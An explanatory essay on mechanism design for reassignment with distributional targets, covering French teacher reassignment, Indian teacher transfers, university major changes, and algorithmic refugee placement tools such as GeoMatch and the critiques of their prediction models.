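France assigns its public-school teachers centrally, first to a region and then to a school. In 2013, about 25,100 of roughly 700,000 teachers took part. About 17,200 were tenured, meaning they already had a post, and 7,900 were new. *Market Design for Distributional Objectives in (Re)assignment* (Combe, Dur and colleagues, 2022) studies the regional stage.

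About half of the tenured applicants wanted to leave Créteil or Versailles, two regions around Paris with many disadvantaged pupils. In maths, only 3 percent of tenured applicants ranked either of them first. New teachers fill the vacancies, and about half of them start in Créteil, Versailles or Amiens. Créteil has about as many teachers over 50 as under 30, while Rennes, the most popular region, has more than seven teachers over 50 for every one under 30. The government can't easily attract experienced teachers with higher pay, because a rigid national scale sets their salaries.

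The current procedure is a form of deferred acceptance. Each region ranks its own teachers first, so nobody loses a post against their will. It ranks the others by points that depend mainly on experience. Experienced teachers can therefore leave Créteil more easily, and beginners replace them.

### No teacher and no region worse off

Combe and colleagues require that no teacher end up in a region she likes less than her current one, and that no region end up with a worse mix of teachers. The planner ranks experience levels for each region, placing experienced teachers higher where staff are relatively young and inexperienced teachers higher where staff are older. A region's mix is no worse if, for every level in its ranking, the region has at least as many teachers at that level or a higher-ranked one as it had at the start.

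This constraint is stricter than a floor on each region's average. Suppose a region that needs experience has two teachers, one with 10 years and one with 2. Replacing them with two teachers who have 7 years each would raise the average from 6 to 7. But the number with at least 10 years would fall from one to zero, so the planner can't make that change.

They proposed two mechanisms, one efficient and one based on priorities. The 2025 version, a CEPR discussion paper, proposes only the efficient one.

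### The efficient mechanism

The efficient mechanism builds on top trading cycles and works in rounds.

1. Each region points to the teacher it values least among its current staff who haven't yet been placed.
2. Each teacher points to her favourite among the regions that she may enter. She may enter a region if she can replace the teacher it points to without leaving it worse off than at the start. She may also enter if it has a vacant post and some new teachers remain to be placed.
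3. If the pointers form a cycle of such replacements, everyone in it moves.
4. If there is no cycle, the planner starts with a new teacher and follows the pointers until they reach a vacant post. Everyone along this chain moves.
5. The planner repeats this with the remaining teachers.

Combe and colleagues illustrate it with six teachers and four regions. Regions A and B need experience, while C and D need younger staff. A and C have two posts each, B has one, and D has one vacant post.

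| Teacher | Experience | Starts in | Regions she would prefer, in order | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | A | D, B, C | C |
| 2 | Low | A | B, C | C |
| 3 | Medium | B | D, C | D |
| 4 | High | C | A | A |
| 5 | Medium | C | B, A | A |
| 6 | High | – | B, A, C, D | B |

In the first round, teacher 2 can't go to B because she would replace the more experienced teacher 3. She points to C instead and swaps with teacher 4, who wants A. The second round has no cycle, so the planner starts a chain with teacher 6, who takes B. Teacher 3 then moves to the vacant post in D.

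Teachers 1 and 5 then swap. A receives a less experienced teacher than the one it loses, but it had already gained from the first swap. A ends with one high-experience and one medium-experience teacher, which is still better than the one high and one low it started with.

The mechanism is strategy-proof and constrained efficient. Unlike in top trading cycles under an average floor, the planner tests each region separately, and a teacher can't change which regions are open to her by misreporting. Regions also release their least valued teachers first. If they didn't, a teacher might gain by lying.

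### The mechanism based on priorities

The second mechanism uses deferred acceptance, with a separate ranking for each post.

- For an occupied post, the current holder comes first. After her come teachers whom the region values at least as much, and nobody else may have the post.
- For a vacant post, new teachers come before tenured ones. Within each group, the region's own ranking applies.

After each application, the region reconsiders everyone who has applied so far and fills its posts one by one, starting with the post held by its most valued current teacher.

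The mechanism is strategy-proof. It also protects the regions if enough new teachers are willing to fill all the vacant posts. Tenured teachers can then move only into occupied posts, so nobody leaves without a suitable replacement.

The result is fair only in a limited sense, because teachers may still have justified envy towards a region's own staff, and tenured teachers may have it towards new teachers, up to the number of vacant posts.

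### What happened in the French data

Combe and colleagues ran the mechanisms on 5,833 tenured and 4,627 new teachers in eight subjects and 25 regions. They left out couples, who get special treatment. Teachers may omit regions they have no chance of getting, so the researchers estimated preferences instead of using the submitted lists. They then averaged the results over 1,000 simulated sets of preferences.

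In the table, "relaxed" means that Créteil, Versailles and Amiens, the three youngest regions, accept any replacement for a teacher who leaves. "Unprotected trading" resembles the efficient mechanism but protects only teachers. Beginners have at most two years of experience.

| | Efficient | Efficient, relaxed | Priority-based | Unprotected trading | Current procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured teachers who move | 1,444 | 1,642 | 0 | 2,470 | 1,952 |
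| Tenured teachers who leave the three youngest regions | 239 | 464 | 0 | 1,018 | 980 |
| Beginners sent to the three youngest regions | 1,344 | 1,440 | 1,041 | 1,844 | – |
| Average rank, tenured | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Average rank, new | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Average rank, all | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

Among tenured teachers, the efficient mechanism narrows the gap in average experience between younger and older regions by about 0.4 years, which is 0.3 years more than unprotected trading does. One round can't change the whole workforce much because fewer than 4 percent of teachers take part.

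No tenured teacher moves under the priority-based mechanism, so its column also shows where they start. On average, this is the region they rank between eighth and ninth. The efficient mechanism moves them up 1.9 places, about three quarters of the 2.5 places they gain under the current procedure. New teachers do 2.9 places better than under the current procedure, because fewer posts open up in the regions they want to avoid. The overall average therefore improves on the current procedure only because new teachers do better, while tenured teachers do worse.

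The priority-based mechanism leaves everyone in place because few teachers want to replace those in Créteil. Many of the teachers stuck there are young, so regions with older teachers rank them highly. If another tenured teacher moved to Bordeaux, someone in Créteil with higher priority at Bordeaux would usually have justified envy. Ordinary deferred acceptance with the same rankings doesn't protect the regions. It lets 894 tenured teachers move and sends only 801 beginners to the three regions with the youngest teachers, but those regions lose some of their most experienced staff.

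The priority-based mechanism does worse even on the usual definition of fairness, which counts every kind of justified envy. It leaves 8,438 teachers with justified envy, compared with 8,206 under the efficient mechanism.

Combe, Dur and colleagues (2026) later measured inequality directly, by dividing average experience in the top fifth of regions by that in the bottom fifth. The efficient mechanism leaves this ratio unchanged at 1.358, while the current procedure raises it to 1.391. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, partly because the later version ranks leaving a post empty in an older region above filling it with any teacher, since filling it would raise that region's average.

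The 2026 version also proves that suitable rankings can keep overall inequality from rising if most teachers stay out of the reassignment. Each round then changes the regional averages only slightly, so the planner can work out in advance whether more experience in a given region would raise or lower inequality, and rank teachers there accordingly.

The paper also tests a variant that lets 1,142 tenured teachers leave the bottom fifth of regions, compared with 190 under the efficient mechanism. But the variant rewrites new teachers' lists to put the three most disadvantaged regions first. Their average rank worsens from 11.5 to 15.3, and the inequality ratio rises to 1.379.

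### When no good mechanism exists

Hafalir, Kojima and Yenmez (2022), in *Efficient Market Design with Distributional Objectives*, consider a planner with a function f that gives a value to each distribution, meaning the number of people of each type at each place. They ask when a mechanism can be constrained efficient and strategy-proof while never lowering f below its starting value or leaving anyone worse off than in the place they already have.

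For some targets, no such mechanism exists. In one example, there are six pupils and six schools with one seat each, and each pupil starts at the school with the same number. Schools 1 to 3 form one district and schools 4 to 6 another. The target is to keep every seat full and have one pupil of each type in each district. The starting assignment already meets this target.

| Pupil | Type | Ranking, down to her own school | Matching M | Matching N |
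|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | b | 6, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | c | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | a | 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | b | 3, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | c | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 2 |

M and N are the only constrained efficient matchings that leave nobody worse off, and whichever one the planner picks, a pupil can gain by lying about her preferences. If the planner picks M, pupil 3 gets her second choice, school 4. But if she claims to prefer her own school to school 4, M violates her right to stay, so the planner has to pick N, which gives her school 5. If the planner picks N, pupil 6 can force a switch to M in the same way, by ranking her own school above school 2.

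Hafalir and colleagues prove that a good mechanism exists if f has a property they call pseudo M♮-concavity. Roughly, if two distributions are good enough, the planner must be able to move them one step towards each other without making either of them too bad. Take any two feasible distributions ξ and ξ′, and any type and place where ξ has more people. Let a stand for one person of that type at that place. The planner must be able to find b so that both new distributions are feasible and

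min{f(ξ − a + b), f(ξ′ + a − b)} ≥ min{f(ξ), f(ξ′)}.

Here b is either nothing or one person of some type at a place where ξ has fewer of that type than ξ′.

A school that wants between 10 and 20 pupils of some type passes this test, because counts of 12 and 18 can become 13 and 17. If it accepted only none or two, it would fail, because both counts would become one. The district target fails the test because M has a type-a pupil at school 3 and N has a type-b pupil there. Exchanging them would leave the first district in M with two pupils of type b and none of type a.

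Minimum and maximum numbers for each type at each school have the required structure, as does a rule that no district may lose pupils overall, even combined with those limits. The French requirement also has this structure because its conditions cover nested groups within a region, such as teachers with at least 20 years of experience and those with at least 18. In the six-pupil example, the groups overlap but are not nested, because a seat limit covers all types at one school and the district target covers one type at three schools.

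The property is sufficient for a good mechanism to exist, but not necessary. The floor of 50 in the earlier three-agent example lacks this property if each agent counts as a separate type. Both 1A-2C-3B and 1C-2B-3A meet the floor. Starting from A, the only step that keeps every seat full is to swap the types at A between the two distributions. This gives one distribution a total score of 190 but the other only 120, below the required 150.

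Now suppose the agents start at 1B-2C-3A and can stay there. The floor allows agent 1 to swap with either agent 2 or agent 3. The planner can let agent 1 choose between staying and any swap that the other agent also wants. This rule is strategy-proof and constrained efficient, and it leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

### Teacher shortages in India

A planner can also put the target first and use teachers' wishes only to limit where they may be sent. India's Right to Education Act of 2009 sets student-teacher ratios and tells governments to move teachers from schools with too many to schools with too few. Mishra, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) design a mechanism for these moves in *Teacher transfers*. Each teacher at a surplus school names the deficit schools she would accept, and the planner either sends her to one of them or leaves her where she is. The transfers may not leave a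 surplus school short of teachers or give a deficit school too many.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, in this setting, reducing the total shortage never conflicts with helping the worst-off schools, although it can in general. A single set of transfers minimizes the largest remaining deficit, the sum of the two largest, the sum of the three largest, and so on up to the total.

They find it in two stages. The first allows fractions of teachers, so if three teachers are available for two schools that each lack three, each school gets one and a half. The second rounds the numbers to whole teachers without losing the property.

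The mechanism is strategy-proof if teachers are indifferent between all the schools they accept, but that is a strong assumption. Suppose schools X and Y each lack two teachers, and two teachers would accept either school but prefer X. If both teachers honestly name both schools, the planner sends one to each. A teacher who names only X is sure to get it if the other names both schools. If both name only X, X is fully staffed and Y still lacks two teachers, whereas honest answers would have left each school lacking one.

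### A floor at the status quo or a higher one

A floor tied to the status quo is always feasible, because the planner can leave everyone in place. It protects people who have a post and regions that already have good staff, but not people still waiting for a post. In all the French simulations, 715 new teachers get no post. The floor also preserves the initial inequality, since it guarantees Créteil only as many experienced teachers as the region already has.

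If the planner sets a higher floor, she may have to move people against their will. Suppose a popular region has two experienced teachers, an unpopular one has two beginners, and all four prefer the popular region. If they can keep their posts, nobody moves. A floor of one experienced teacher in each region would force one of the experienced teachers to leave. Hafalir and colleagues point out more generally that if everyone likes their current place best, the only matching that respects their right to stay is the one they started with, so the planner gets none of the improvement she wanted.

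Setting the floor below the status quo gives people more freedom to move. In France, relaxing it for the three regions with the youngest teachers lets 225 more tenured teachers leave them and brings in 96 more beginners, or 2.3 departures per extra beginner. Under unprotected trading, 779 more leave and 500 more beginners arrive, or 1.6 departures per extra beginner. The first departures therefore seem to harm these regions less than later ones. IPP's *How can we improve teachers' mobility* describes an earlier proposal that would let the authorities decide whether mobility in the least attractive French regions should rise, fall or stay the same.

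Chinese universities use a similar margin when students want to change their major. In Cheng, Yu and Zheng (2025), *Efficient Major Transition Exchange under Distributional and Dual Priority-respecting Constraints*, one university keeps each major between 90 and 110 percent of its enrolment for the year by capping arrivals and departures at 10 percent each. Such caps can block moves that wouldn't affect enrolment. If 15 students want to leave a major of 100 and 15 others want to join it, at most 10 can go each way, even though the major would still have 100 students if all 30 moved.

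## Refugee placement tools in use and who bears the cost of an average target

Several governments and resettlement agencies use algorithms to help decide where refugees live. *Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025) compares the four main tools. GeoMatch and Annie Moore search for the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and refugees don't rank places. Match'In and Re:Match collect refugees' preferences and needs but don't predict employment. None of the four sets a floor on the average outcome and then follows refugees' wishes.

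### The four tools

| Tool | Where | What it looks for | What refugees can express | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch | Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States | Highest average predicted employment | No ranking of places; Dutch staff record family ties in an interview | Swiss trial results published in 2026; Dutch trial phase since 2025; American pilot since 2023 |
| Annie Moore | United States (HIAS) | Highest expected number of people in work | No ranking of places | In use since 2018, still a pilot in mid-2025 |
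| Match'In | Four German states | Municipality closest to a person's wishes and needs | Questionnaire on seven areas of life | Pilot ran from 2023 to 2024 |
| Re:Match | Eight German municipalities | Municipality closest to a person's wishes and needs | Questionnaire | Two pilot phases between 2022 and 2024 |

The Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch. Swiss officials have used it to help place more than 1,000 families, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*. Global Refuge, whose records Acharya and colleagues used under the agency's former name, has generated recommendations for more than 1,600 people.

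Researchers at Oxford, Lund and Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed Annie Moore, which also checks whether a locality has the services a family needs. Resettlement officers can override its recommendations.

GeoMatch scores a family's placement by the chance that at least one member finds work, while Annie Moore adds up the members' chances. Suppose a husband has a 60 percent chance of work in town A and his wife has none, while in town B each has a 35 percent chance. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds work is 60 percent in A and about 58 percent (1 − 0.65²) in B. GeoMatch therefore gives A the higher score, and a planner using it may send the couple there even though the wife has no chance of a job. The expected number of workers is 0.6 in A and 0.7 in B, so Annie Moore gives B the higher score.

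Match'In is for adults without a spouse or family who are waiting in German reception centres. They answer questions about social ties, living conditions, work, education, health, leisure and advice, and can give one area double weight. The program excludes unsuitable municipalities, builds a profile of an ideal one from the answers, and ranks the remaining municipalities by how closely they match it. Re:Match scores municipalities in a similar way for Ukrainians who are in Poland or plan to flee Ukraine.

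People who answer these questionnaires influence the ranking of municipalities but don't decide it. They may have a reason to answer strategically. Strasser Ceballos and Kern point out that Match'In participants know which municipalities are taking part and can tailor their answers to get a particular one.

Maximising the average outcome is equivalent to setting the minimum average at its highest feasible level. GeoMatch and Annie Moore do this unless staff override them, and preferences count least at that level, as in the study of 561 American families. Match'In and Re:Match have no requirement on the average outcome. To run the constrained priority mechanism, an agency would need both employment predictions and refugees' own rankings.

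The Dutch reception agency, COA, uses a numerical employment target to define success for its placement project, not to decide which assignments are acceptable. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project plan aims to raise refugees' employment in the first year by four percentage points, or one third, which implies a rise from about 12 to 16 percent. If COA treated 16 percent as a floor, it could give up any predicted employment above that level to place more refugees where they want to live.

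### Predicted gains and measured gains

The first evidence for GeoMatch came from back-tests in 2018, in which its developers had the algorithm reassign refugees whom officials had already placed, then compared predicted employment with actual employment. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* puts the average gain at roughly 40 to 70 percent. *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration?*, by Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, cites 41 percent for the United States and 73 percent for Switzerland.

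The Swiss trial by Bansak and colleagues found a relative gain of only 10 percent. The comparison with the back-test isn't exact, because the back-test covered people with one type of residence permit and used data on whether they spoke French, which wasn't available to the algorithm in the trial.

The predicted gain also depends heavily on how researchers build the model. Three studies have simulated this kind of matching with the same survey of refugees in Germany, where officials assign people to the 16 federal states almost at random. One of them is *Beyond Proxy Variables*, by Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern.

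| Study | Prediction model | Predicted relative gain in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Strasser Ceballos and Kern | A separate model for each state | 98% |
| Strasser Ceballos and colleagues | One model for all states | 8 to 22% |
| Kappenberger and colleagues | One model for all states, with an adjustment for each state | about 5% |

The studies define employment differently and use different samples, so the choice of model can't explain the whole range. But Kappenberger and colleagues think separate models are the main reason for the larger gains in the 2018 back-tests. In their data, the smallest state had only 177 respondents, and a model trained on so few people makes larger errors, which worsens the winner's curse.

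J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes plans for a randomised trial of GeoMatch in the Netherlands and for COA to adopt the tool if the results are good. By mid-2025, only one of the two German questionnaire tools, Re:Match, had a published evaluation, which covered its first phase.

Hainmueller (2026), who helped develop GeoMatch, reviews 181 publications in *Policies for Refugee Integration* and concludes that the available cost evidence favours better placement, lifting work restrictions and investing in services with lasting benefits. The review also lists effectiveness and cost at scale among the main gaps in the evidence.

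### Which groups gain

Average employment can rise while some groups and regions fall further behind. Kappenberger and colleagues simulated arrivals in Germany from 2016 to 2021, running each assignment rule 100 times. The algorithm that maximised employment raised refugees' employment by up to 60 percent in the states where they already did best, and lowered it in others. It tended to send people with good prospects to the successful states and people with poor prospects to states with problems such as high unemployment.

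The researchers measured inequality between groups by comparing the groups' average outcomes with a perfectly equal distribution. Maximising employment widened the gap between men and women in men's favour, but made no measurable difference to inequality by region of origin, religion or years of schooling.

However, Strasser Ceballos and Kern used the same survey and found larger employment gains for women than for men. The effect on women seems to depend on details of the model, so an agency would need to check it on its own data.

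Women could lose out because their predicted chances of finding work are low. In the survey, 5 to 8 percent of women found work within three years, compared with 25 to 29 percent of men. If a model predicts that a woman's chance is between 2 and 6 percent in every state, her placement can change the expected number of jobs by at most 0.04. An algorithm that maximises the total is therefore unlikely to give her a seat that would raise someone else's chance more.

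Under a floor, the same narrow range would help her, because placing her in any state would use little slack. But if the model has missed real differences, her true chance of finding work might be 2 percent in the state she prefers and 15 percent in another, and she would give up the better chance without knowing it.

Strasser Ceballos and colleagues tested how well such models identify the people who find work. They trained models on 4,520 refugees who arrived in 2014 and 2015, and tested them on 927 who arrived in the next two years. They marked the 160 people in the test group with the highest predicted chances of finding work.

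| Predictors | Share of all later workers marked | Women | People from Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used by GeoMatch | 34% | 0% | 4% |
| Wider set, without sex, origin or religion | 39% | 20% | 26% |

The wider set of variables includes work experience, intention to work and hours of childcare, which an agency could ask about on arrival. Leaving out sex, origin and religion did not reduce the predicted gains from reassignment. The result for women looks worse than it would be in a real placement, because GeoMatch uses each person's predicted chance of working and doesn't classify people as likely or unlikely to work. A woman with a low predicted chance could still be placed in the right state if the model ranked the states correctly for her.

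Strasser Ceballos and Kern ran their simulation with two targets, employment and social activity, which includes contact with other people and membership of organisations. Maximising employment raised predicted social activity by 14 percent, while maximising social activity raised it by 56 percent and employment by 28 percent. About 88 percent of refugees would live in a different state under one target than under the other. The size of these gains is as doubtful as that of the 98 percent employment gain. But the choice of target clearly matters to refugees who care more about a social life than a quick job.

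### When the ordinary assignment would have done better

Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* how often an algorithm would harm a group of refugees, meaning that fewer of its members would have found work than actually did under the ordinary assignment.

This definition doesn't protect each person. Suppose only the first of two refugees finds work under the ordinary assignment, but only the second would have found work if the algorithm had swapped their places. Under this definition, the swap doesn't harm the group, even though it would have left the first refugee without a job.

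The researchers created 5,000 artificial groups of 100 refugees and ten places, so they knew everyone's true chance of work. They gave the algorithm predictions that were 60 percent too high in half the places and 60 percent too low in the rest. To create the ordinary assignment, they took the assignment with the highest true chances of work and shuffled some of the placements. The table shows how many of the 500 test groups the algorithm harmed.

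| Placements shuffled in the ordinary assignment | Algorithm knows the true chances | Faulty predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 69% |
| A quarter | 24% | 55% | 45% |
| Half | 14% | 41% | 34% |
| All | 6% | 16% | 16% |

Even an algorithm that uses people's true chances of employment harms some groups, because people can find work by luck in places where their chances were poor.

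The correction starts from past groups, for which the agency knows who found work. If everyone who found work stays in the same place and only the others move, the number in work can't fall. Lee and colleagues compute the smallest change to the predictions that makes the algorithm choose such an assignment. Nobody knows which new arrivals will find work, so Lee and colleagues train a neural network on the past groups to estimate the right changes. The guarantee applies only to past groups. For new arrivals, the network reduces harm but doesn't prevent all of it.

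The correction helps most when officials already place people well, because their past decisions contain useful information. Germany and Switzerland have traditionally placed refugees almost at random, which is closer to the last row of the table. In that row, harm is rarest but the correction has no benefit. It is unclear how often real groups would be harmed, because errors of 60 percent are large and the researchers could not obtain real refugee data.

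### The dispute over GeoMatch in the Netherlands

Alajak and colleagues worked with journalists from Follow the Money to examine 35 Dutch documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They argue that GeoMatch puts the average outcome ahead of individual refugees, risks discrimination, and leaves refugees and staff little power to challenge a placement.

Until 2016, officials distributed refugees with residence permits among municipalities by population, without considering jobs. After that, COA staff interviewed each refugee and recommended one of 35 labour market regions, taking account of work, close family and medical needs, and sometimes wider family ties. GeoMatch gives staff three suggestions, and they can add up to three of their own. A separate official then chooses, without direct input from the refugee. Staff can't see which factors led to a suggestion, so they can't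 explain it to the refugee.

COA presents the tool as more objective than its staff's intuition, and expects it to increase employment and reduce welfare spending while respecting municipal quotas. Mohamed and Smith (2026) argue in *Ethically Informed Algorithmic Matching and Refugee Resettlement* that algorithmic matching of refugees with sponsors and services can support larger and better-informed resettlement if its designers take ethics seriously.

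One of the critics' main objections is to how GeoMatch handles people who arrive at different times. Because a seat given to one family is no longer available to a later one, the algorithm also considers future arrivals. Suppose a family has a 30 percent chance of work in region X and 28 percent in Y, and the next family will probably have 50 percent in X and 20 percent in Y. Sending the first family to Y lowers its chance of work by 2 percentage points, but leaves a seat in X for the second family, whose chance would be 30 points higher there than in Y.

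In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Alajak describes this as giving the region to whoever has the slightly better chance there. But the algorithm's choice depends on how much each family would lose by going elsewhere. If the first family had a 60 percent chance in X and 58 percent in Y, the second would still get X, although its chance there is lower. A rule that maximises the average therefore favours people with better prospects only when they also gain more from the best places, as in the example from Freund and colleagues and in the German simulation by Kappenberger and colleagues. The critics' concern is reasonable, but the documents don't show that people with better prospects have been favoured in the Netherlands.

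Alajak and colleagues also object that age, sex, marital status, language and country of origin influence the predictions far more than work experience does. In the region around Eindhoven, a technology centre, experience in automation and IT counted for less than a fifth as much as factors like age or marital status. This is hard to reconcile with COA's claim that it matches refugees' skills to regional demand, especially since the model has no data on current vacancies.

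Whether it leads to discriminatory placements is less certain. If being male raised the chance of work by the same amount in every region, sex would be an important predictor but would have little effect on who goes where. COA would need to compare assignments made with and without such characteristics to detect discrimination in placement. The developers' savings estimate, a rough guide to how much these characteristics matter, falls from €5.3 million to €4.5 million a year when they leave out sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. The critics say this difference shows that ethnic profiling is central to the business case, but it also suggests that COA could keep about 85 percent of the projected savings without those predictors.

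Two choices about GeoMatch's data affect what an average employment target would mean. GeoMatch counts refugees as employed if they held any job, even for one day, during their first year in municipal housing. A planner could therefore meet a floor on this measure by sending people to regions with plenty of short-term work. The developers also excluded people who had moved to a second or third region, because it is unclear which region to credit for their later jobs. About a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, and Acharya and colleagues used such moves to infer preferences. Excluding these people removes some of the best available evidence about where refugees don't want to live.

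The critics want COA to reconsider GeoMatch. Until COA has resolved their concerns, they want it to use the tool at most for voluntary advice with a full explanation. Refugees could then weigh the predicted chance of work against their other wishes. COA expects GeoMatch to help allocate more than 35,000 refugees a year and, according to Utrecht University, intends to introduce it on a large scale.

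### How prediction errors affect a floor

A minimum average outcome applies to predicted outcomes, because nobody knows the actual outcomes at the time of placement. People can therefore lose a preferred place for a gain that never occurs.

Suppose two cities, A and B, have one seat each, and two families each have a true 30 percent chance of work in either city. Family 1 prefers A and family 2 prefers B. By accident, the model predicts a 20 percent chance for each family in its preferred city and 40 percent in the other. If the predicted average must be at least 35 percent, the planner has to send both families to their second choice. The predicted average is then 40 percent, but the true average is 30 percent, the same as if both families had got their first choice.

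Errors in the opposite direction can make a floor too weak. If the model predicts 40 percent in the preferred cities but the true chance there is 20 percent, the planner grants both wishes and believes she has met the floor. The two kinds of error don't simply cancel out, because the assignments that pass a high floor are the most likely to contain overestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse. As a result, the planner refuses the most wishes where her predictions are least reliable.

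The German simulations show how much the choice of model could matter. Suppose 15 percent of refugees find work under the current system and a planner sets the floor at 20 percent. With the 98 percent gain that Strasser Ceballos and Kern predict, employment could reach about 30 percent, leaving plenty of room to accommodate people's preferences. With the 5 percent gain from Kappenberger and colleagues, it could reach only about 16 percent, so no assignment would meet the floor. A planner who used the first model when the second was right would turn people away from places they wanted and still miss the floor.

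The planner can reduce this risk by pulling a model's estimates towards the average when the model has few records for a place or a type of refugee, as the researchers in New York did for schools. In the example with two families, all the predictions would move towards 30 percent, and the planner would see that a floor of 35 percent could not be met. She could also check predicted gains against real outcomes, as Bansak and colleagues did with American data.

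Placements can make predictions that were accurate at first wrong. Kappenberger and colleagues ran a simulation in which the size of each community changed as new people arrived. For refugees from Western Asia, the largest group, this lowered predicted employment and raised predicted social contact with people from elsewhere. A planner who keeps using scores from old records may therefore refuse people a place based on job prospects that earlier placements have already changed.
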